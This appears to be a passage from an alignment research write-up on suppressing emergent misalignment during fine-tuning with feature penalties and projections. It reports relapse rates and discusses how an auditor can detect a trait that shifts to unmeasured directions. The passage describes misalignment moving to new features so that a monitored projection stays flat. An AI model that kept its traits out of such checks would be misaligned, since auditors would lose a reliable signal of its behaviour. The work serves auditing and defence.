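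$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{tuned}}-z_k^{\text{original}})^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{original}}-z_k^{\text{tuned}})^2\Big]$$

Here *z* is a feature's strength on a token of a training answer, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One pass through a dataset of incorrect financial advice normally made 40% of answers misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of this incoherence. Unlike Nadaf's projection, the penalty left the narrow behaviour largely intact. Across six training domains, an intermediate penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% while lowering performance on the narrow task by only about 4%.

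When the researchers trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They considered three explanations:

- The features may have changed their meaning, so that the penalty no longer acted on the original mechanism.
- Other features at layer 20 or earlier may have taken over.
- Later layers may have learned to produce misalignment from an activation that still looked harmless at layer 20.

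The third explanation would resemble fine-tune D, but misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20, so it did not require changes in those layers. Replacing each generated token's layer-20 activations with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, so the behaviour depended on something in those activations. When the researchers repeated their search on the relapsed model, they found new layer-20 features that could steer misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept the misalignment rate consistently lower in further training.

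This supports the second explanation and makes the relapse look like fine-tune B. The evidence against a change of meaning is weaker, because it rests partly on the autoencoder still reconstructing activations accurately, which it could do even if some features now played a different role.

A penalty on training answers also doesn't guarantee that the blocked features stay flat on other prompts. Confirming that the relapse is a case of changed behaviour with a flat projection would require measuring those features on the prompts that produced the misalignment.

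A second example involves a trait direction itself. Nadaf reports that when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a persona vector during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. This closely resembles the auditor's problem, because the penalty suppresses the same quantity she measures.

Nadaf's projection did not fail in this way. After two epochs the misaligned rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training. His projection left fewer ways around it because it was a hard constraint on several dimensions at three layers, while *BLOCK-EM* used a soft penalty at one layer. It may also matter that the *BLOCK-EM* models kept learning to give bad advice, so any feature that helped with it could still lower the loss. Nadaf's model gave no bad advice when tested. A third or fourth epoch might still have raised its misaligned rate.

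### Telling prevention from a poor indicator

Suppression is most likely to prevent a behaviour when learning that behaviour would no longer help the model fit the training data. Inoculation seems to work this way, as does preventative steering when the added vector is strong enough. Suppression can also work by blocking so much that the model doesn't learn the behaviour another way, as in Nadaf's experiment, but the model may then also fail to learn what the training was meant to teach. When a method blocks only a few directions and the model still learns the narrow task, an unchanged projection onto the trait direction is poor evidence of good behaviour, especially after long training.

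An auditor could use the training loss to check which case applies. Drake and Eberstadt measured how fast the loss on insecure code changed as they steered a model towards misalignment. In the original model the slope was −0.52, so moving along the direction made the training data easier to fit. After full fine-tuning it was about −0.004, because the model had learned the task without using the direction. If the slope is strongly negative before suppressed training and near zero afterwards, the model has probably learned to fit the data another way. This may be harmless, as it was in their fully fine-tuned model, so the auditor would still need to test the model's behaviour.

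She should also keep at least one trait direction out of training. If its cosine with the blocked direction is 0.8, 36% of its squared length is orthogonal to that direction, so it can still detect movement that the block doesn't cover. But neither direction would detect a trait that moves to an unrelated feature, and she would then need to extract a new direction or search for other features, as described earlier.
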